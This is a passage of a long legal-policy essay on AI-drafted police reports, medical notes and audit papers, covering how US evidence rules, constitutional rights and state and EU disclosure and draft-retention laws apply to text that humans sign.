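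Fenzel was less strict in a second case. On November 12, police in the Phoenix suburb of Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute. The officer disclosed using Draft One and stated that they had reviewed and edited the report and believed it matched their recollection. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but wrote that the weight of the evidence was "limited" because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed.

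Fenzel found no probable cause for a felony assault charge because, according to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and hadn't moved towards the alleged victim. He relied on an AI-drafted text for those details too, although the Australian draft shows that software can get this kind of detail wrong.

The county prosecutors' office had warned police agencies about AI use in an email dated November 10, two days before the Gilbert arrest, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). Tom Van Dorn, the office's liaison to the police, admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted from a disclosure, and he offered a draft. In it, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation.

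That wording might reassure a judge, but it would be misleading for many reports. Draft One also chooses which facts to include. An officer who attached the template to such a report would be misdescribing how he wrote it, in a statement meant to restore confidence in his word. A more useful disclosure would name the product and what it worked from, and identify the passages that the officer compared with the video. (Some states now prescribe their own wording, as the next section explains.)

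### Decisions made before trial

Fenzel made both decisions at a stage when a judge often has little information besides the police report, and the officer often isn't there to answer questions. The same report influences charges, bail and plea offers.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1101, most of the federal rules of evidence don't apply to grand juries, warrant applications, preliminary hearings, bail or sentencing, and many states have similar exemptions. Courts have to make these decisions quickly, and a mistake about probable cause usually does less damage than a mistake about guilt. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a judge can decide whether there was probable cause for an arrest without a full hearing with witnesses.

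Nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, so an AI-drafted report of the scene may never be checked for accuracy, according to an article on FlaglerLive, a Florida news site.

The Constitution still imposes some limits where the rules of evidence don't apply. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in a manslaughter case because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the dead victim speaking to the court. The appeals court found that this made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair", according to ABC News. The ruling casts little doubt on a police report that the officer has properly reviewed, because an officer, unlike a dead victim, can correct the words that software attributes to them.

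Defendants can attack a sworn statement more directly under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision about search warrants. They must show that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then removes the false statement and considers whether the rest still supports probable cause. Suppose police get a warrant based on a neighbour's report of drug deals, a strong chemical smell and a resident's admission, but the AI made up the admission. The judge may well find the other two facts sufficient.

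Under *Franks*, a judge removes a false statement only if the officer made it knowingly or recklessly, not just carelessly. An officer who checked the draft and missed one wrong word has made an innocent mistake, so the sentence stays in. Swearing to the draft without opening it seems much closer to recklessness, though no appeals court appears to have decided the point. The defendant would also need evidence of how the officer reviewed the draft, and departments rarely have any.

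A small error in a report can affect a court's decision on whether a search was lawful. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a briefing for elected prosecutors, gives the example of a car owner who refuses a search while a passenger advises him to allow it. If the draft attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a court could wrongly conclude that the owner agreed. The defence can question the officer and play the video at a hearing on the search, but that hearing won't take place if the defendant pleads guilty first.

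### The officer's evidence at trial

At trial, the prosecution normally has to call the officer as a witness instead of relying on his report. Under Rule 602, he can testify only about things he knows personally. His own testimony that he saw something is usually enough to meet this requirement.

An officer can testify about a punch he saw even if an AI wrote the sentence about it in his report. But if the camera picked up a remark he never heard, he can't testify that he heard it, and the prosecution would have to play the recording. Green expects defence lawyers to argue in cross-examination that the AI wrote the report, and to challenge the officer's ability to confirm its details first-hand.

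A police report is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because the jury can't watch the person who made the statement answer questions about it. Rule 803(8) has an exception for public records, but in criminal cases it doesn't cover what police officers observed. The prosecution therefore generally can't prove that a suspect had a knife by giving the jury a report that mentions one, no matter who drafted it. Some courts admit routine entries, such as the serial numbers of guns.

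The defence can still use the report to challenge the officer if his testimony differs from it. Suppose a model wrote that the suspect held the knife in his left hand, and the officer signed the report without noticing. If he testifies that it was the right hand, the defence can confront him with the report as his own earlier statement, because he signed it.

Civil courts are more willing to admit police reports. In a lawsuit over a car crash, the court can admit the officer's recorded observations unless the other side shows that the report is untrustworthy. AI drafting gives that side a new argument, but a judge will probably want evidence of a problem with the particular report or tool.

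Signing a machine draft can also change how the hearsay rule treats it. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. An unsigned draft may therefore fall outside the rule, although any person's words it quotes would still be hearsay. Once an officer signs the draft, it becomes his statement.

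Rule 612 lets a witness refresh his memory with almost any document, including one somebody else wrote, so an officer can use an AI-drafted report. If he reads it on the stand, the opposing lawyer can inspect it, ask him about it and show relevant parts to the jury. If he read it beforehand, the judge decides whether fairness requires giving the other side access. These protections depend on the witness being able to distinguish what he remembers from what he has just read, which he may not be able to do if the draft had already altered his memory.

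If the report doesn't bring back the officer's memory, the prosecution can use Rule 803(5), the exception for *recorded recollection*. The officer must once have known the facts but no longer remember them well enough to testify fully. The officer must also have made or adopted the report while the facts were fresh, and the report must accurately reflect what the officer knew. A lawyer can then read it to the jury, but only the opposing side can introduce it as an exhibit.

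An AI-drafted report can qualify because the rule covers records that a witness "adopted". Axon's default acknowledgement fits the rule well, since the officer declares that the report matches his recollection. But by the time of the trial he no longer remembers the event, so he may be able to vouch for the report only by describing his habit of checking before he signs. A log showing that he signed a long draft 40 seconds after requesting it would badly undermine that claim.

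A careless signature could do the most harm when the officer has forgotten the facts. The jury would hear the model's sentences as evidence, and cross-examining him about those facts would achieve little.

### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives people accused of crimes the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Most statements that people make to the police mainly to help prove a crime are testimonial.

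*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) applied this to a laboratory report on a driver's blood alcohol. The prosecution called a colleague in place of the analyst who had tested the sample. The colleague hadn't watched the test, and the Supreme Court held that this substitution violated the defendant's rights. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites the case as requiring the technician responsible for a report to appear for cross-examination.

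Unlike the substitute analyst in Bullcoming, an officer who signs a machine draft was at the scene, so the defence can question him about what he saw. But an optional Axon setting lets an officer generate a report from a colleague's recording. If he then testified about what the colleague had seen, he would be in much the same position as the substitute analyst.

Even an officer who was there may be unable to explain some of the wording. If the defence asks why the report describes the suspect as "lunging" at him, he may only be able to answer that the software generated the word. The constitutional right to confront witnesses probably doesn't extend to questioning the software. Courts have usually held that the right doesn't cover output a machine produces by itself, such as a GPS location, because no human witness made the statement.

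Prosecutors also can't avoid the rule by presenting someone else's statement as background. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as Furman recounts, an expert repeated an absent analyst's findings to explain the basis of his own opinion. The Supreme Court held that disclosing testimonial hearsay to the jury this way violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Similarly, an officer can't make a neighbour's accusation admissible by signing an AI summary of it. The defendant is entitled to question the neighbour, whose exact words may differ from the summary.

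### Which drafts the defence can see

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later cases, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused and could affect the outcome. This includes evidence that undermines a prosecution witness, and evidence that only the police have. A machine draft could qualify if somebody kept it. The draft would help the defence a great deal if, for example, it included a driver's two refusals of a search and the officer deleted both before signing. It would not help if the officer had only changed "stated" to "said".

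In federal cases, once a prosecution witness has testified, the Jencks Act gives the defence access to his earlier statements about the subject of his testimony. These include written statements that he signed or otherwise adopted. An officer's signed report qualifies, but an earlier AI draft probably doesn't, because the officer hadn't yet approved it.

These duties don't help if the draft no longer exists. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. A department that leaves Axon's default setting in place, and so keeps no drafts, would probably not meet that test. (The next section covers laws that require departments to keep them.)

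Plea bargaining reduces disclosure further. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors, before a plea agreement, to disclose evidence that only undermines a witness's credibility. A defendant could therefore plead guilty without learning that the officer had left serious AI errors in other reports.

Green expects some defendants to demand information about the tool as well, including its accuracy record, algorithms and training data. Vendors consider much of this proprietary, so prosecutors may be unable to get it even if a judge orders them to disclose it.

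### Medical notes and audit papers

Medical notes reach juries much more easily than police reports. Rule 803(6) is a hearsay exception for records an organisation makes regularly in the course of its work, including any opinions and diagnoses in them. Someone with knowledge of the events must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time they happened. A hospital employee who understands the record-keeping system can establish this without the doctor in court. The other side can keep the note out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

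An ambient scribe takes its information from the conversation between doctor and patient, who have the knowledge that the scribe lacks. That should be enough for most of the note, but not for an invented "denies nausea", which nobody with knowledge supplied. The party who objects still has to prove that the line is false or the note untrustworthy, which could be difficult if the clinic has deleted the recording.

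The patient's own words need a separate exception. Rule 803(4) covers statements made to get a diagnosis or treatment, because patients have a good reason to tell their doctors the truth. That makes what the patient said more trustworthy, but not necessarily a model's paraphrase of it. Suppose a tenant tells her doctor, "I slipped on the stairs", and the note records that she "tripped on a broken stair". If she sues her landlord, the difference could decide the case.

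Courts have dealt with a similar problem when people speak through interpreters. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal appeals court treated translated words as the speaker's own after considering who had supplied the interpreter, how skilled the interpreter was and whether there was a motive to mislead. A judge could ask comparable questions about an ambient scribe. But a scribe leaves out most of what the patient says, which an interpreter is not supposed to do, so its note is harder to treat as the patient's own words.

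A signature matters more when someone uses the record against the person who signed it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement that a party made or adopted isn't hearsay when the opposing side offers it. A patient suing her doctor can therefore use the note he signed against him, and investors suing an audit firm can use working papers that its employees signed as part of their jobs. The doctor or the firm could argue that the software got a sentence wrong, but would have to explain why the signer didn't correct it.

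### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

A proposed federal rule on AI evidence would not affect most signed police reports. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, Rule 707, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Justice Department cast the dissenting vote. Under the published text, as National Law Review quotes it, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if it would count as such coming from a human witness.

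Those standards come from Rule 702. Before an expert can give a jury her opinion, the judge must find that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and that she applied reliable methods properly. Rule 707 is meant to stop parties from avoiding this check. Furman's report gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

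The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's revised version refers to artificial intelligence instead. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

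On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment until it heard from experts in technology and law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

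Even if the committee revived Rule 707, it would cover only the equivalent of expert opinion. "The car drifted out of its lane" is an observation any witness could make, so the rule wouldn't apply to it even if a model wrote the sentence. The revised version also concerns evidence presented at trial, so it wouldn't have affected Fenzel's decisions about probable cause.

A diagnosis is a harder case because it is an expert opinion. Suppose an ambient scribe writes "likely viral gastroenteritis", the doctor signs the note, and the hospital offers it at trial without calling her. The revised rule's text doesn't cover a human who adopts the AI's words. If the doctor made the diagnosis herself and the software only wrote it down, a court would probably treat it as her opinion. But if the software suggested the diagnosis and she signed without considering it, she would be more like a witness who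 only ran the software.

If the rule did apply, the vendor's settings could affect whether the note was admissible. The committee's draft explanation suggests that judges review what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A hospital would find it harder to satisfy a judge if its AI scribe had deleted both the audio and the original draft.

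Lawyers disagree about whether courts need the proposed Rule 707. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) argues that parties can already challenge AI output under the rules on relevance, authenticity, personal knowledge and hearsay. It predicts that Rule 707 would turn ordinary disputes over evidence into routine technical litigation. According to Furman, the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, urged caution, partly because states tend to copy the federal rules and might then find this one hard to change as the technology develops.

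For police reports at trial, Becker's argument is fairly convincing, because the existing rules generally keep the report out of evidence and make the officer testify. It is much weaker for bail hearings and plea bargains, where those rules don't apply.

### Should prosecutors refuse AI-drafted reports?

These early stages are central to law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's argument in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. American law sets standards for what the police and courts may do to someone, from reasonable suspicion for a brief stop to proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. Courts have traditionally applied these standards to the facts in officers' written narratives. Ferguson argues that "AI-generative suspicion" is now replacing those narratives.

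Ferguson warns that AI drafts may fill legal gaps as well as factual ones. For example, an officer may have had only a vague feeling about a driver, but the draft might describe the driver as "nervous and evasive", which sounds more like a legal reason to detain him. Ferguson expects AI drafting to affect misdemeanours and minor felonies especially, because police investigate them less and grand juries play little part.

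He also contrasts a narrow view of police reports, as a tool for processing cases, with a broader view of them as a way to hold officers accountable. An accurate draft may be good enough on the narrow view, but on the broader one something is lost even if every fact is right, because the officer no longer has to work out for himself how to justify what he did.

Ferguson's claim that AI suspicion is replacing the old standards seems too strong. The officer still decides whether to stop someone before any draft exists, and the judge applies the same legal test. But his concern about how drafts influence judges is reasonable, and nobody seems to have tested whether judges find probable cause more often when AI drafted the report.

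According to Green, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce that they wouldn't accept AI-assisted police narratives, in September 2024. They thought officers reviewing a lot of material on a deadline would miss small errors, though they hoped such reports would soon become reliable.

They were also concerned about the officer's future cases. Their office keeps a "Brady list" of officers who have made untrue statements or whose testimony it can't rely on, and warned that certifying a false report could put an officer on the list. Green notes that prosecutors may have to tell defendants in an officer's later cases about even an unintentional error.

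Other prosecutors have taken less formal steps. Mary Moriarty, the county attorney in Hennepin County, Minnesota, said police had assured her office that they wouldn't use AI to write reports. Jones reported that the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, urged caution in September 2026.

A ban is difficult to enforce. The experienced reviewers in the Manchester study couldn't distinguish AI-assisted reports from ordinary ones, so prosecutors have to rely on officers or departments to disclose the use of AI. Part of King County's reasoning is also weaker now that departments can have Axon keep the original draft. If the draft contains the same error as the signed report, it is some evidence that the officer overlooked the error and didn't invent it, but it also shows that he failed to correct it.

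Supporters of the tools argue that cross-examination and body-camera video are enough to protect defendants. The argument is strong in cases that go to trial. The jury can watch the arrest, and the defence lawyer can pause the video where the report is wrong and ask the officer to explain. Before body cameras, a defendant often had only his own word against the officer's.

But someone has to watch the video first. Suppose a public defender has 80 open misdemeanour cases with 45 minutes of footage each. Watching all of it once would take 60 hours, and some clients would have to answer a plea offer before she had watched their footage. The video also can't show whether a trooper smelled alcohol.

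A judge who doubts an AI-drafted statement could ask the officer about the facts that matter most. Federal judges can take sworn evidence by telephone when they issue warrants. A similar call in a case like the Maricopa one might take a few minutes. The trooper could swear in his own words to the speed, the smell and the roadside tests, and the judge could find probable cause without working out who wrote the report.

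## Which rules require a record of who wrote what?

Until recently, a police department usually couldn't find out which sentences of a signed report its software had written. In July 2025, EFF reported, based on Axon's manuals and records from police departments, that Axon's Draft One didn't save the machine draft or any later version. The draft was gone once the officer had copied the text into another company's records system and closed the browser window.

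Draft One's audit trail recorded only requests for drafts, signatures on the acknowledgement statement and changes to the settings. A *provenance record* also stores evidence of which text came from the machine and which from a person, when it was written, and what source material it came from. The audit trail could show that an officer requested a draft at 11:40 pm and signed at 11:52, but not whether the officer or the software had written that a man "lunged".

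Some departments couldn't list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One", which appeared in a disclosure that officers had to leave at the foot of each report. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could find only the reports written while they had the automatic disclosure turned on, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records. Axon had been tracking the reports internally all along, and exported a list when Frederick asked for help.

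Axon's product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't store drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every version. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor records one person's thinking, while an AI-assisted report combines an officer's work with the output of a company's product.

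EFF has the better argument on authorship. If an officer types "lunged" and then changes it to "stepped", both words are his, and a lawyer can ask him why he changed it. If the software wrote "lunged" and he left it in, he may not know why the word is there. But Axon is right that stored drafts create more work for prosecutors.

### California's law on police reports

California's SB 524 requires police to keep the AI draft of a report. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. CalMatters (2025) published the enacted text along with earlier versions, which differ in important ways.

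Every police agency must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name each AI program used and to include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The enacted law allows this disclosure to appear either on every page or "within the body of the text". A 12-page report could therefore include it only once, and a lawyer who received only an extract might never see it. KVPR (2025) and Police1 reported that the disclosure must appear on every page, which earlier versions of the bill did require.

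The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". Axon's default statement makes a weaker claim, that the officer believes the report matches their recollection, so a California department that keeps it probably falls short of the law. The stronger claim is also harder to make honestly. If a neighbour reports hearing a shot, the officer can verify that she said so, but not that anyone fired.

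The agency must keep the first draft, which the law defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report. One early version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what changed, but not whether the officer or a supervisor changed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), the public defenders who sponsored the bill described in their letter of support an audit trail that would also identify anyone who made changes, but the enacted law does not require that identification.

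The audit trail only has to identify the person who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from. The agency must keep this trail as long as it keeps the report, but SB 524 doesn't require it to keep the footage that long. Years later, a defence lawyer could have the draft, the signed report and a reference to footage that no longer exists.

Under another clause, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. Suppose the software writes that a driver refused a search, and the officer corrects this to say that the driver agreed. Without the clause, a lawyer might use the draft against the officer as his earlier account. The defence could still use the draft to show that the software had made an error, or that the officer had deleted something true, because the clause doesn't make the draft secret.

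SB 524 applies to software that drafts from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It doesn't seem to cover an officer who types a few notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes in the result, although that text could contain the same errors. The law also sets no penalty for losing a draft and doesn't require courts to exclude a report that lacks the disclosure.

California agencies should now have the drafts researchers need to measure what share of errors officers catch. But according to EFF, the state exempts police narratives from its public records law, so outsiders would still need a department's cooperation to see them.

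### Utah and the states without a rule

Utah's SB 180 came first, taking effect on May 7, 2025, almost eight months before California's law, but it is easy to overlook. Police1 called California the first state to require disclosure, and EFF's July 2025 investigation described a Utah disclosure bill as still under consideration. The executive summary of *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a guide for police leaders by Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), covers Utah's broader AI legislation but omits SB 180.

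The final text of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police reports created wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclaimer saying so. The report's author must also certify that they have "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. The law covers other police records too, and any generative AI, so it applies to officers who use chatbots, a case California's law seems to miss. But it doesn't require departments to keep a draft or an audit trail.

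The certifications also differ, since Utah officers certify that they read and reviewed the report, while California officers certify both that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. If an officer reads a draft carefully but doesn't notice that a "no" is missing, his certification is true in Utah but false in California. An officer who signs without reading the report makes a false statement in both states, even if the report is accurate.

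Utah's certification addresses the problem of unread drafts more directly, but it is difficult to check without the draft. SB 180 was already in force when software in Heber City drafted a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog. If the officer had deleted that claim and signed the rest, the law would have required only a disclaimer and his certification that he had read the report.

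The Utah Legislature's SB 205, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required each department to publish a list of its AI tools' safeguards, such as minimum editing and planted errors, and to state whether it required them, left them off or let employees bypass them. A defence lawyer could then have looked up whether the officer's department had switched off the safeguards. According to FastDemocracy's history of the bill (2026), the Senate passed it 28–0, but the House ended it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause.

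Police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, but no state law specifically required them to keep the original draft or disclose the AI's role, according to *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post relaying reporting by Cowboy State Daily. Gay Woodhouse, a former state attorney general, said it would be "awful to lose a case because you used AI and didn't disclose it."

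New York legislators held a hearing on police AI on November 30, 2026. Tyler Nims, who heads the state attorney general's police misconduct office, urged them to require agencies to disclose their AI tools and publish their policies, according to *Police use of AI in New York* (2026). These disclosures would tell the public which departments use AI, but a defendant also needs to know whether AI helped write the report in his case.

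Pressure can also come from courts and prosecutors. In Maricopa County, Grigg reported, prosecutors emailed police after a commissioner questioned AI-assisted statements. Such pressure works faster than legislation, but a judge can't work out which facts the officer supplied from a disclosure alone, unless someone has also kept the draft.

### What Axon's software now keeps

In 2025, supporters of SB 524 disagreed about whether Draft One could comply with the bill. The public defenders wrote that the software already had everything the bill required and that departments would only need to change their settings. EFF pointed out that the software didn't keep the first draft. When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using Draft One.

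According to Axon's May 2026 user guide, police departments can now keep Draft One's original drafts, a feature designed to help them comply with "new legislation". The setting is off by default, to give departments time to update their record-keeping policies. Axon offers it only to American police, so the Canadian officers who were piloting Draft One in June presumably couldn't use it.

Axon stores the text that the officer sees before moving it into the report to edit, but not the edited versions. The stored text also leaves out the headers, footers and planted errors, because the software adds those later. Staff with permission to generate reports can download the drafts as a plain text file, with details of their origin. A defendant has no direct access and must get a draft from the police or prosecutors.

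The stored draft doesn't always show where a sentence came from, because Axon still doesn't keep the details that officers type or dictate before the software writes the draft. Suppose the draft includes "I could smell marijuana" but nobody mentions a smell on the recording. An officer who typed that detail in has no way to prove that he did. SB 524 requires a record of the footage but not of what officers add.

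Officers can also ask Draft One to shorten, lengthen or add details to a draft before they accept it. The guide doesn't explain which version Axon keeps if they do. A first version that left out a denial could matter to the defence even if the officer never moved that version into the report.

One Axon setting automatically deletes a draft when the department deletes all the recordings it was based on. If a California department keeps its videos for two years and its reports for ten, that setting would delete the draft eight years too early. Axon advises such departments to leave the setting off and keep drafts indefinitely.

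If a department using Axon's own records system redacts a narrative under a partial seal, the software deletes the whole original draft. Because the redacted report survives, a California department would have to download the draft before redacting the narrative to be sure of complying with SB 524. Axon recommends that departments download drafts they want to keep, but the software doesn't do this automatically.

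The guide also describes a usage report covering all of a department's Draft One users, which EFF couldn't find in the software's documentation in 2025. Lafayette could presumably now get a list of who had used the tool and when. But where officers paste their text into another company's system, Axon holds the draft and that system holds the signed report, so someone still has to match the two and compare them.

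### What health-record rules require

American health-record rules also deal more with who did something than with who wrote the words. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and clinics to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' electronic health information. A hospital can comply with a log showing that a doctor opened a note at 5:10 pm and signed it at 5:11, without marking which sentences an ambient scribe wrote.

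Federal law on electronic signatures is even less strict. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, an electronic signature can be a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so a click can be a valid signature whether or not the doctor read anything first.

Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations sets stricter rules for electronic records that the agency requires, such as those from drug makers and clinical trials. A signature on these records must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as "review", "approval", "responsibility" or "authorship". Time-stamped audit trails must record changes without obscuring the earlier text. If ordinary medical notes followed these rules, a doctor could sign for review of an AI draft without implying that she had written it, though she could still select "review" without reading the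 note.

Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review all records created with AI in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients about this use. Because the duty to review is a condition of diagnostic use, it is unclear whether it covers an AI scribe that only drafts the note. The law doesn't require clinicians to keep the draft or any evidence of the review.

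Auditors have stricter documentation rules than clinicians, but those rules don't require anyone to identify AI-drafted sentences either.

### When review replaces disclosure

In Texas, reviewing the record doesn't remove the duty to tell the patient about AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer and instructions for contacting a human in AI-generated messages to patients about their health. But it exempts messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

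The exemption has a sensible purpose. It gives clinics a reason to have someone check a message before sending it, and it keeps warnings off text that a clinician has adopted as her own. If every message carried a warning, patients would probably stop noticing it.

But the law doesn't require the clinic to keep proof that anyone read the message. Suppose a clinic uses AI to draft 1,000 messages, 50 contain a serious error, and its clinicians miss 70% of those, about the share doctors missed in Biro's simulation. Patients then receive 35 faulty messages, none of which needs a disclaimer. If the clinicians instead press "send" without reading, patients receive all 50, still without a disclaimer. The clinic has then broken the law, but a regulator would struggle to show it because the records may look much the same in both cases.

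The European Union makes a similar exception. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They don't have to if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

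Most police reports, medical notes and audit working papers fall outside this rule because nobody publishes them to inform the public. The rule might cover a published audit opinion or a consultant's report to a government. If Deloitte had published a report like its Australian one in the EU, it could have argued that it didn't have to tell readers about the AI, despite the invented references, because people had reviewed the AI's output and the firm was responsible for the report.

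| Rule | Must someone disclose the AI? | What must the human do? | Must anyone keep the machine draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524, police reports | Yes | Review, and verify that the facts are true | Yes |
| Utah SB 180, police records | Yes | Read and review for accuracy, and certify it | No |
| Texas SB 1188, diagnostic use of AI | Yes, to patients | Review records created with AI | No |
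| California AB 3030, messages to patients | Not if a provider has reviewed the message | Review is optional | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), published text | Not if someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Review is optional | No |

These exemptions accept review in place of telling the reader that AI drafted the text, so they are only as good as the review. A legislature could keep the incentive to review but require evidence of review for the exemption, such as a log of when the reviewer opened and signed the text, plus occasional checks of a random sample. Possible checks might discourage people from sending 50 messages in two minutes, but the logs and checks would add to the paperwork that AI drafting is meant to reduce.

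### The case against keeping drafts

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, opposed SB 524 partly because of the cost of storage, training and officers' time. Storage is the weakest part of this objection. A 500-word draft takes up about three kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need less space than an hour of body-camera video. Staff time is a more serious concern. A prosecutor's office that spent five minutes finding and checking the draft behind each of 10,000 reports would need more than 800 hours. Software could compare the texts, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether a difference mattered.

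The association also objected to keeping all drafts and warned that the law might cover spell-checkers. By the time of the July 2025 committee analysis, the bill largely addressed both objections, because it required keeping only the first draft and limited its definition of AI to tools that generate report narratives.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping drafts. A draft can include a bystander's remark about her health, which the officer rightly deletes as irrelevant. The same words are on the recording, but the draft may outlast it and is much easier to search. A fabrication can be worse, because the recording doesn't contain it. If the software invents a threat and the officer deletes it, the false accusation stays on file in the draft. Restricting access to the draft would reduce this risk, as would attaching the signed report so that nobody reads the draft alone.

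SB 524 bars vendors from selling or otherwise using the police information shared with them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But it lets them access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement", which could cover a lot of product development.

Vendors' conflicts of interest give the public another reason to want drafts kept. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company selling both report-writing software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports portray that equipment. Axon, for example, sells both Tasers and Draft One. If its software tended to leave out Taser failures, officers might add some of them back, and readers couldn't see the pattern from the signed reports alone. Stanley describes this incentive but gives no evidence that any company has acted on it. Comparing drafts with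 recordings from many cases would be one way to check for such omissions.

The police association's strongest objection was that defence lawyers could use AI disclosures to attack honest officers. Because California's required sentence covers reports written "either fully or in part" with AI, a report with one generated paragraph carries the same disclosure as one the software wrote almost entirely. A retained draft can help the officer answer such an attack by showing how much he wrote and what he corrected.

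Keeping the AI draft can also expose an officer to unfair questions. Suppose he makes 20 changes, 18 of them to style, and misses one wrong word. A lawyer could ask why he had time to change "exited" to "got out of" but not to correct a statement about her client. The question might embarrass a careful officer, but it is also a fair test of how he reviewed the report, and he could answer by explaining what he checked against the video. If the department had deleted the draft, the lawyer could still point out the wrong word, and the officer would have no record of the errors he did catch.

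## Who answers when a signed record is wrong?

When an American lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the other side can look the case up, the judge can demand an explanation, and the court's order is usually public. Police officers and doctors seldom face similar scrutiny, so lawyers provide the best evidence on what happens to people who sign AI-drafted text without checking it.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

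In federal civil cases, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposes the duty to check. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If she cites a case without looking it up, she violates the rule even if she sincerely believes the case exists. Under Axon's default wording, an officer vouches for what he believes and remembers, but makes no promise about how he checked it.

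Until 1993 a lawyer's signature also certified that she had read the paper. The drafters removed that certification as unnecessary, because nobody could carry out the other duties without reading the paper.

Lawyers can't delegate these duties either. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, Scalia (1989) wrote for the Supreme Court that a signer can't leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate", and that courts could punish only the signer, not the law firm. The 1993 amendment kept the personal duty but reversed the ruling on firms, which must now share responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional.

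In a New Mexico immigration case described by Thomson Reuters, the lawyer Felipe Millan filed a freelance lawyer's brief without checking it, and several of the cases it cited didn't exist. Millan said he hadn't invented them and had meant well, but the court upheld its decision to refer him to the state bar.

### How many filings, and what they cost

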